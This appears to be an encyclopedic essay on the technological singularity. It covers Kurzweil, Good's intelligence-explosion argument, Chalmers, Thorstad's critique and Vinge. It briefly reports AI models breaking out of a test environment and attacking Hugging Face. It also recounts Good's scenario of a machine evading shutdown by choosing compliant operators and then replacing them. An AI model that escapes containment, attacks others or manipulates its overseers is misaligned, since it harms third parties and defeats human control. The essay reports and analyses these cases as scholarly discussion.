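# The technological singularity: whether it is a coherent goal and whether AI research assumes it

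## What the word means and what is in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, breaks with all earlier history. Futurists took the word from mathematics and physics in the second half of the twentieth century, and for decades it appeared mostly in science fiction and a small literature about the far future. In 2026, people who run some of the largest AI companies were using it to describe the present.

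Technology leaders disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported the remark alongside a matching post from Elon Musk. In December, Altman told another podcast that humanity stood "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, places us in its "foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The payments company Stripe told investors that the singularity began on 1 January 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (2026). As Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed threshold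 that anyone could measure, so Altman's description could change between July and December without any change in the facts about AI.

### The mathematical and physical senses

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no sensible value. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, gives the example y = 1/x. As x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to a millionth, y grows from 1 to 10 to a million, and it exceeds any given number once x is close enough to zero. At zero itself, y has no value, because nothing multiplied by zero makes 1. Calling the value "infinity" doesn't help much, since y goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero from the negative side. The function is well behaved everywhere else, and its formula shows exactly where the singularity is, whereas most people who talk about a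 singularity in human history offer no formula.

The physical sense comes from black holes. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that when a very massive star collapses, its matter is squeezed towards zero volume. Density is mass divided by volume, so it grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Physicists mostly interpret this infinity as a sign that the theory has stopped working at the centre. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* likewise says in its definition that the equation heads for infinity and no longer gives physically useful results.

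The event horizon surrounds the centre at a finite distance, and nothing inside it, including light, can escape. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers from a London think tank, argues that the horizon explains the metaphor best because people cannot foresee what follows superhuman intelligence, just as an outside observer cannot see into a black hole. At the horizon, unlike at the centre, the equations still work and no density becomes infinite. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist whose 1993 essay spread the term, emphasised a limit to prediction, which fits the horizon. Writers who fit growth curves that reach infinity on a particular date use the word in a sense much closer to the mathematical one, as in 1/x.

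### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The earliest known use of "singularity" about human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

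Ulam paraphrases the remark in a single sentence and doesn't say whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". The passage doesn't mention machines that outthink people. That idea was probably familiar to von Neumann, since a few pages later Ulam describes von Neumann's unfinished work on automata and his interest in the nervous system, but Ulam doesn't connect these to the remark. In the sentence just before it, von Neumann worries that people may stop valuing abstract science and that quite different things may come to occupy their minds. In that context, the end of familiar human affairs could as easily mean a change in people's interests as a change in who is most intelligent.

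The word "essential" may have been a private joke. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function of complex numbers behaves far more wildly than 1/x does near zero. However close you stay to the point, the function comes as close as you like to every complex number. Ulam writes a good deal about von Neumann's humour but gives no hint whether this was a joke.

Later writers have turned the sentence into a stronger claim. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter presents the words as von Neumann's own, leaves out the clause about how people live, and takes the point to be that progress is exponential. That is a claim about a particular kind of curve, and Ulam never makes it. Eden describes von Neumann as forecasting the singularity's arrival. Neither reading is outlandish, but saying that change looks as if it is approaching something is much weaker than forecasting that it will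 get there. Von Neumann's actual forecasts had a mixed record. Ulam says he made amazingly good guesses about the Second World War, but also that almost as soon as it ended he believed another calamity was extremely likely.

### Kurzweil's definition and dates

Kurzweil's definition is the most familiar. In the 2005 chapter, the singularity is a future period in which technical change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil bases this on a "law of accelerating returns," under which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so that computing power and much else grows exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year or faster. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines until nobody can tell the two apart. To illustrate the pace, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent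 than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, and one of their first inventions would be a way to become even more intelligent.

Kurzweil says that growth stays finite throughout and that there is, strictly speaking, "no discontinuity"; the curve only looks vertical to people who haven't merged with the technology. A graph of progress would therefore show no special point at the singularity, so dating it requires a judgement about how much change is enough. Kurzweil chose 2045, the year by which he projected that machine intelligence would exceed all human intelligence about a billionfold.

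*The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, keeps both the date of the singularity and the merger. It also keeps 2029 as the year when a machine will pass a valid Turing test, meaning that it can converse in text so well that people can't tell it from a person. The sequel is more explicit that the word "singularity" is a metaphor, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. The 2005 book described the singularity as a period, but the sequel describes it as an event, the expansion of human brains with layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil apparently doesn't remark on this change.

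Kurzweil also writes that "we have kept on schedule", but the book's own numbers support this only loosely. By Kurzweil's account, the power of information technology was doubling about every year in 2005. The sequel gives a doubling time of about sixteen months for the computing that a dollar buys, and reports that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much as it did in 2005. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have made that about 260,000 times. The comparison is rough, since the older figure covered speed and capacity as well as price, and an 11,200-fold gain is still enormous. But Kurzweil has kept the same date despite the slower growth, which suggests that the date never depended very tightly on the growth rate.

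In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark's evidence includes AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Kurzweil could accept all of this evidence and still be right about 2045, because he uses the word for a merger of humans with machines, while Clark uses it for a pace of progress.

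Clark's looser sense seems to be becoming the more common one. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders use the word in much the same way. Sceptics tend to use a stricter definition. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some people took this as a sign that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's criteria are a sensible test of whether an AI has become independent, but they don't test Clark's claim, which would hold even if every AI did exactly what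 its owners wanted.

### Neighbouring terms

People who discuss the singularity also use several related terms and do not always keep them distinct. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is an intelligence far above the human level in nearly all fields. Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system improves the AI that will make the next improvement; I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends on it. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its speed is disputed, and the accounts Eden collected put its length anywhere from a few hours (a "hard takeoff") to several decades.

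Even AGI, the most modest of these terms, has no fixed meaning. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI already existed. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* reports that recent research papers disagreed and proposed new ways to measure it. None of these developments automatically leads to the next. AGI could exist for a long time without a takeoff if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

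### Forecast, goal and assumption

Even people who mean the same thing by "singularity" may treat it as a forecast (something they expect), a goal (something they try to bring about) or an assumption (something their plans take for granted). A schoolteacher who reads Kurzweil might expect a singularity in 2045 and dread it, but keep paying into a pension that matures in 2050. That teacher has the forecast without the goal and, if anything, is saving on the assumption that the singularity won't happen.

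Real positions are harder to classify. Altman said in July that the singularity would be "hugely positive". In the December interview that Sanders describes, he was not especially confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it may go. Altman therefore expects a singularity and hopes it will be good, but is wary of the most direct route to it. His July remark doesn't establish that OpenAI is trying to bring about a singularity, though it may be. Stripe is a clearer example of assuming one. Free Press Journal reports that Stripe told investors it had run its business for eight months on the basis that the singularity had begun. A payments company can act on that assumption without trying to bring a singularity about.

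For Kurzweil in 2005, a "singularitarian" was someone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life. Others use the word for people who also think they should act, either to bring the singularity about or to make it go well. These two aims are easy to confuse, and they can conflict. In the sequel to his 2005 book, Kurzweil treats the singularity's arrival as more or less given but its outcome as open. He writes that the transition could profoundly improve life or put human survival in question, and that we should work for a safe approach. Someone with that outlook might well want to slow the transition down.

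People who build AI find it hard to keep forecasts and goals apart, because their forecasts are partly about their own actions. Clark admits to being both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the agents behind it. When someone in that position says the singularity is under way, the statement is partly a report on what their own company is doing and intends to keep doing. The distinction still matters because the two kinds of claim need different evidence. Events will settle a forecast, whereas a goal has to be definite enough that someone could tell whether they had reached it, and it needs reasons for pursuing it. A research plan assumes a singularity only if something in the plan would change if the researchers stopped believing in one, regardless of how often the company's chief executive talks about it.

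Eden found that writers on the singularity disagreed enough about its causes, its timescale, and whether it was an event or a period to cast doubt on whether the notion was coherent. This raises the questions of whether the singularity is definite enough for anyone to aim at, and whether AI research aims at it anyway without giving reasons.

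## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that machines will far surpass human intelligence takes up one paragraph of a paper by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is mostly about how a brain or a neural network might store and recall meanings. The argument comes near the start, where Good considers what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth.

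### The paragraph and its forecast

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. He says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would soon be far less intelligent than the machines. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

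The film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paragraph tend to drop that proviso. In *The Singularity* (2010), for example, the philosopher David Chalmers ends the quotation at the comma just before it. The proviso is strange because it relies on the machine, once switched on, to tell people how to control it, which helps only if the machine is already well disposed towards them. In his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, Vernor Vinge credits Good with the essence of the runaway but complains that he doesn't pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

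In the paper's conclusions, Good says it is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it will transform society in an unimaginable way. Three years earlier he had guessed 1978. No such machine had been built by either date. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language well, which is a fair description of today's leading systems. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.

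Later writers attached the word "singularity" to Good's argument. He does not use it there, and according to Barrat he never did. Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word: a loose one (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a moderate one (Good's intelligence explosion). He takes the moderate sense as the core meaning.

In the 1965 paragraph, Good doesn't say how fast an explosion has to be. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes an explosion of science, and a note defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that has occurred before in any science. This definition doesn't require any quantity to become infinite, and checking whether such an explosion has happened doesn't require measuring intelligence. Good's 1965 claim that intelligence itself would explode is bigger and harder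 to test.

### The premises, stated and unstated

Good's conclusion needs more premises than he gives. He states the first three of these, and the argument relies on the other three as well:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than itself.
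4. All intellectual activities lie on one scale, so a machine that is better overall is also a better designer.
5. Each gain in intelligence makes the next gain no harder to achieve.
6. Nothing outside design slows the loop.

Even the stated part of Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that is a better designer than people may not be able to design something better than itself. Chalmers fills the gap by pointing out that people designed the first machine, so if it can design something better than the best that people can design, it can design something better than itself. That works if "people" means everyone who took part, but Good's definition compares the machine with any one man, and nobody expects one man to build it. A machine could outdo each engineer at a company and still fall short of the whole company. Running thousands of copies of the machine might make up the difference,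 if someone can pay for them.

The assumption of a single scale matters from the second generation onwards. Good expects his machine to design computers, translate languages and write poetry. Suppose it designs a successor that writes much better poetry but is no better at designing computers. Most people would consider the successor an improvement, but the chain of improvements would stop with it.

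Good's argument requires only a weaker premise about difficulty than the one above. Improvements can get harder, as long as the machines' ability to find them grows faster than the difficulty. A machine that is twice as good at design but faces a problem four times as hard will take twice as long to solve it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes this premise among its conditions for an explosion.

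The loop also includes steps other than design. If designing a new machine takes a month, and building the chips and training the machine takes two years, a designer that works instantly would cut the cycle from twenty-five months to twenty-four.

Good answers some objections. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could improve itself a little at a time instead. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good thinks it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This is the closest he comes to estimating how hard the next step would be, and he doesn't derive it from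 anything. In 1962 he had supposed that going from a machine with a baby's latent intelligence to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost.

Good is also more open about limits in the 1962 paper. He wonders whether a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, as some businesses and countries do. He considers the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, leaving us with machines that are "merely fantastically useful", though he bets against it. An editor of the volume added that some problems might remain unsolved for a long time even with a very good artificial intelligence, and gave psychical research as the example. These doubts are hard to reconcile with Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because a machine could be good enough to start the loop of machines designing better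 machines, and the loop could still reach a ceiling a few generations later.

### Survival, and Good's change of mind

Good's paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." This sentence states a goal and a deadline before Good has defined the machine, and it does not address how an explosion would work.

His reasons for the goal are thin. In the section on the machine's value, he says it will give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, which nearly repeats the paper's first sentence. He adds that such machines might solve the problems that "microbes and men" have created, along with the social problems the machines themselves will cause. He doesn't argue there that nothing else could solve these problems, or that the machine has to come early. Barrat attributes the goal to Good's concern about the nuclear arms race,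 pollution and war, and to his having seen computing machines help defeat Germany. This is plausible, and Good later associated the first sentence with the Cold War.

Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubts that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost. But in the same passage he says that the value could be positive or negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant. If the value might be minus one megakeynes, these figures no longer justify building the machine.

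Barrat reports that Good later reversed his view. After Good died in 2009, his former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written in 1998, when he received an award from a computing society. In the note, Good quotes the opening sentence of his paper and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks people can't prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compares people to lemmings.

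The passage Barrat quotes is specific enough to leave little doubt about what Good meant, although the report rests on a single unpublished note and "suspects" is a cautious word. Barrat calls the note a U-turn by a man he had always grouped with the optimists, but a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) shows that Good had these fears much earlier. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In 1970 he called for an association to study the implications and said he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also explained that being ready to switch off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend as its operators older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots.

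Good therefore knew about the danger all along, but he changed his mind about how likely it was. He seems to have still expected an intelligence explosion, since his fear that machines will take over makes most sense if he still thought they would surpass us. Virginia Tech, where he had been a professor, reissued the opening of his paper in 2005 with the first sentence unchanged, but a reprint is poor evidence of what he believed by then.

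### Chalmers's version

Chalmers wanted an argument laid out clearly enough that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. With the timescales he stipulates, the argument runs:

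1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Each line of the argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. The argument can still fail, because not everything that would prevent a singularity counts as a defeater. It fails, for example, if machines turn out to be unable to design better machines.

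Chalmers has two arguments that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, the premise that there will be AI is the least controversial of his premises, and some people in the industry think it has already come true.

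The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He notes that biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't make the babies more intelligent. Simulating a brain more and more accurately isn't extendible either, because past a certain point you just get the same brain. Machine learning looks much more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The leading systems of 2026 are products of machine learning, so this premise has also held up well.

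Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument with the missing premises added. AI₁ is the first machine that exceeds its creators, and δ is the ratio of its intelligence to theirs. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as its creators, it can design an AI₂ that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself, which can design an AI₃, and so on. After enough steps the result is superintelligence. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, over as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

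Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It assumes that some ability amplifies itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that program better still. It also assumes that another ability people care about, perhaps scientific reasoning, rises along with programming. This assumption is narrower and easier to test than Good's single scale of intelligence, though someone still has to show that the two abilities rise together. Chalmers finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

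### Two series that start the same way

The argument depends mostly on the proportionality thesis. If human designers score 100 for intelligence, the first machine scores 110, and the thesis holds exactly, then each later generation scores 10% higher than the one before. Chalmers also describes the possibility that a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
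|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | about 10,670 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the score passes a hundred times the human level at generation 49. With halving gains, it never exceeds about 121.4, however many generations there are, and the steady series reaches almost that score in two generations. In both cases machines improve themselves recursively and every machine is better than its designer, but only the steady gains produce an explosion.

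Nobody could tell from the first machine alone which series they were in, and the second would still leave some possibilities open. Suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number, which gives 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. This series matches the halving series for two generations but has no ceiling. Even so, it would need about 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundred times the human level. Diminishing returns can therefore rule out an explosion in practice even if they set no theoretical limit.

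The table also leaves out time. At one generation a year, the steady series takes 49 years to grow a hundredfold, and at one a week it takes less than a year. If every generation takes equally long, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to. Growth can become infinite by a particular date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which finds such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models had suggested.

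Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. He replies that a 10% gain would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10%. As support, he says that Turing differed relatively little from an average person in design ability, but Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. He adds that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. He thinks people are more likely to prevent a singularity, or decline to produce one, than to find that it is impossible.

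### Thorstad's case against the growth claims

Earlier sceptics mostly denied that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that machines would have it soon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants both for the sake of argument. He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

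He first argues that the claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence to raise it, because sustained accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is rare. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, which would be spectacular by most standards, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. This is a fair objection to people who expect superintelligence within days, but a weaker one to Chalmers, who allowed decades. *The singularity* (Chalmers 2012), his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, but "rapid" can describe a wide range of speeds.

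Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law), but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers won't escape this, because the problem itself gets harder regardless of who works on it.

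I think he is right about the difficulty, but the chip example cuts both ways.

 

Chips kept improving for four decades because companies kept adding researchers and money. In an intelligence explosion, the supply of researchers also grows, because each improved machine can do research and people can run more copies of it. Whether growth speeds up depends on whether research effort or difficulty rises faster. Thorstad acknowledges that several defenders of the hypothesis already build falling productivity into their models, but he argues that even a modest rate of decline compounds into a very large drop over many cycles.

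Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. Thorstad lists mining materials, building factories and generating electricity as slow parts of improving AI. Any one of these could hold up the loop. Yet research at ten times its present speed would still fit a decade of progress into a year. That isn't an explosion in Thorstad's sense, but it would feel like one to most people.

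Thorstad also argues that hardware faces physical and financial limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physical limits exist and expects an explosion to reach them eventually, but he sees little reason to think that human intelligence is anywhere near them. Thorstad instead expects growth to slow along the way, each time it meets a constraint, even one that engineers later get around.

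The last of the five reasons is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would say that they have.

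The problem with this evidence is that it depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points and then another 400, its odds against its old self go from even to ten to one and then to a hundred to one, so they rise exponentially while its rating rises linearly. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential gains. They could name the odds, but that would settle little, because Chalmers had already warned that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one. Both sides need a measure of how good a system is at improving AI, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts provide.

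#### Objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad argues that the two leading philosophical defences don't meet the standard of evidence that these reasons set. He doesn't claim that the reasons make a singularity impossible.

Thorstad attacks Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person. It is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were easy to find, and it can't show that gains stay proportionate over a long series. The table above illustrates this, since every series in it starts with a gain of 10%. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. And the proportionality thesis requires designers to produce better designers, but it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

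These objections succeed. They leave the proportionality thesis with very little evidence, but they don't show that it is false. Chalmers claimed just "some plausibility" for it, and on his account gains of 10% would have to continue for only about fifty generations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more detailed case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (roughly, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how strongly the system resists improvement). An explosion needs a lot of effort and low resistance for a sustained period. Thorstad finds three of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance believable but too weak. Engineers might quickly improve the first simulated brain, give an AI much more to read, or run it on better hardware. All of this may well happen,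 but Thorstad sees no reason why it should carry a machine to superintelligence, and he notes that humanity has gained only so much from having the Library of Congress.

Thorstad thinks two more of Bostrom's reasons merely restate the conclusion. One is that a single clever insight in software might be enough, and the other is that AI might cross a threshold of general reasoning and begin to improve itself quickly. Both are possible, but Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

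Thorstad's most damaging objection is to the historical evidence Bostrom uses to support faster-than-exponential growth. Bostrom derives this growth by supposing that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. That would mean that systems become easier to improve as they get better. But the effort behind Moore's law rose about eighteenfold, so chips were becoming harder to improve. Bostrom's formula may still be right, but this history is evidence against it.

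### What has happened since, and the replies

Most of Thorstad's evidence about AI itself predates the current generation of systems. Besides the 2022 survey, he relies on "scaling laws" from 2020 and 2021, which describe how a neural network's errors fall as its developers increase its data, computing power and size. The errors fall by a power law, so each improvement of the same size requires a larger increase in these inputs than the one before. Since then, AI systems have solved long-standing mathematical problems and begun to operate laboratory equipment, as Jack Clark of Anthropic told an audience of economists in October 2026.

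These results are consistent with the scaling laws, but they change what the laws seem to imply. A system can go from useless to useful for research as its errors fall slowly and steadily, without any sudden change in the trend. Thorstad mentions sudden new abilities in a footnote and asks for an argument that they make a singularity likely. Such an argument is still needed, because a system's ability to prove theorems doesn't establish that its successors will keep improving over dozens of generations. But it is now harder to infer from small gains on a test that the consequences will be small.

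The debate has also moved from whether machines could do AI research to what would limit them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI could set off an explosion through better software alone.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the sceptics' answer that researchers must eventually test their ideas in experiments that use a great deal of computing power. In that case thinking and computing are complements, like cooks and ovens. Past a certain point, extra cooks in a kitchen with one oven don't produce more dinners. Computing power limits progress less if better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance by picking the right ones. The sceptics' argument is a version of Thorstad's bottleneck that economists can try to measure.

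Some defenders of the intelligence explosion have also stopped treating it as obvious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its best-known advocates, recasts Good's argument as a question about the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence, and calls it an open problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are divided over whether recursive improvement is possible, when it might come and how dangerous it would be. Many reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, although ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026.

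*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is the most direct reply to the philosophers' criticism, and it concedes much of that criticism, accepting that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. It maintains that recursive self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly and by enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's objections about growth are much weaker against this claim, because it doesn't require growth to continue through several orders of magnitude.

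Thorstad's partial answer is that anyone who gives up the singularity hypothesis has to work harder to show that AI could cause a catastrophe. Slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and everyone else time to react, and less powerful machines may not be able to destroy humanity even if they try. That demand is reasonable, but it concerns danger and leaves open how large a burst of self-improvement to expect. If AI made its own developers ten times as productive for two years and then levelled off, Thorstad would be right that there had been no singularity, but those two years could still contain twenty years' worth of progress.

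## Vernor Vinge's Singularity as a limit to prediction

Good's argument is about how machines might come to far surpass people. The novelist Vernor Vinge was more interested in what anyone could know about the world after that. He thought people could know very little, so for him the singularity was also a limit to prediction. It is hard to tell how strict a limit he meant, because he worded the claim differently almost every time.

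### The 1983 column

Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used the term this way in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. He then used it in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole.

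Commentators usually explain Vinge's metaphor by referring to a black hole's event horizon. In 1998, Vinge accepted "prediction horizon" as part of what he meant, but he also described a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it. He added that he had never meant that anything becomes infinite.

In part of the column, Vinge complained as a novelist that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He gave his reason more plainly in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*. Once something smarter than people exists, he said, the creative impetus no longer comes from people, so what follows is "in some sense unknowable", though he didn't specify in which sense.

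### Four routes and a deadline

Vinge set out the idea at length in *The coming technological singularity*, which he wrote for a NASA symposium in March 1993. The event he has in mind is the use of technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence. He sees four ways it could happen: computers might "wake up"; a large computer network might wake up together with its users; people and computers might become so closely connected that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

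Good's machine is only one of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge considers. He calls the routes that start from people "intelligence amplification" and thinks they are probably much easier than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He suggests research projects such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and developing brain implants that would give stroke victims a 100-bit-per-second connection. He had hoped this approach would also be safer, but he ends up unsure, because amplifying a few individuals could create a sinister elite, and people have inherited a deadly attitude to competition that a machine built from scratch might not have.

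The extra routes make it harder to tell whether the singularity has happened. Vinge says that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. If a superhuman test score were enough, the singularity would have begun by 1993. He clearly didn't think it had, so he needs a higher standard for a person working with a machine, but he doesn't give one.

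Vinge writes that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. His estimate relies largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. Some others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could have been ten billion times too weak to match the brain. Vinge accepts that if they were right, there might never be a singularity. He also expects many false starts in developing the software, so his window assumes that these wouldn't last long.

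### Two essences and a third mark

In his 1993 paper, Vinge describes the essence of the singularity in two different ways. After quoting Ulam's report of von Neumann, he writes that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thinks, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Later he imagines a future in which hardware stops improving, nothing ever wakes up, and there is never "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". When he introduces the name, he describes a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

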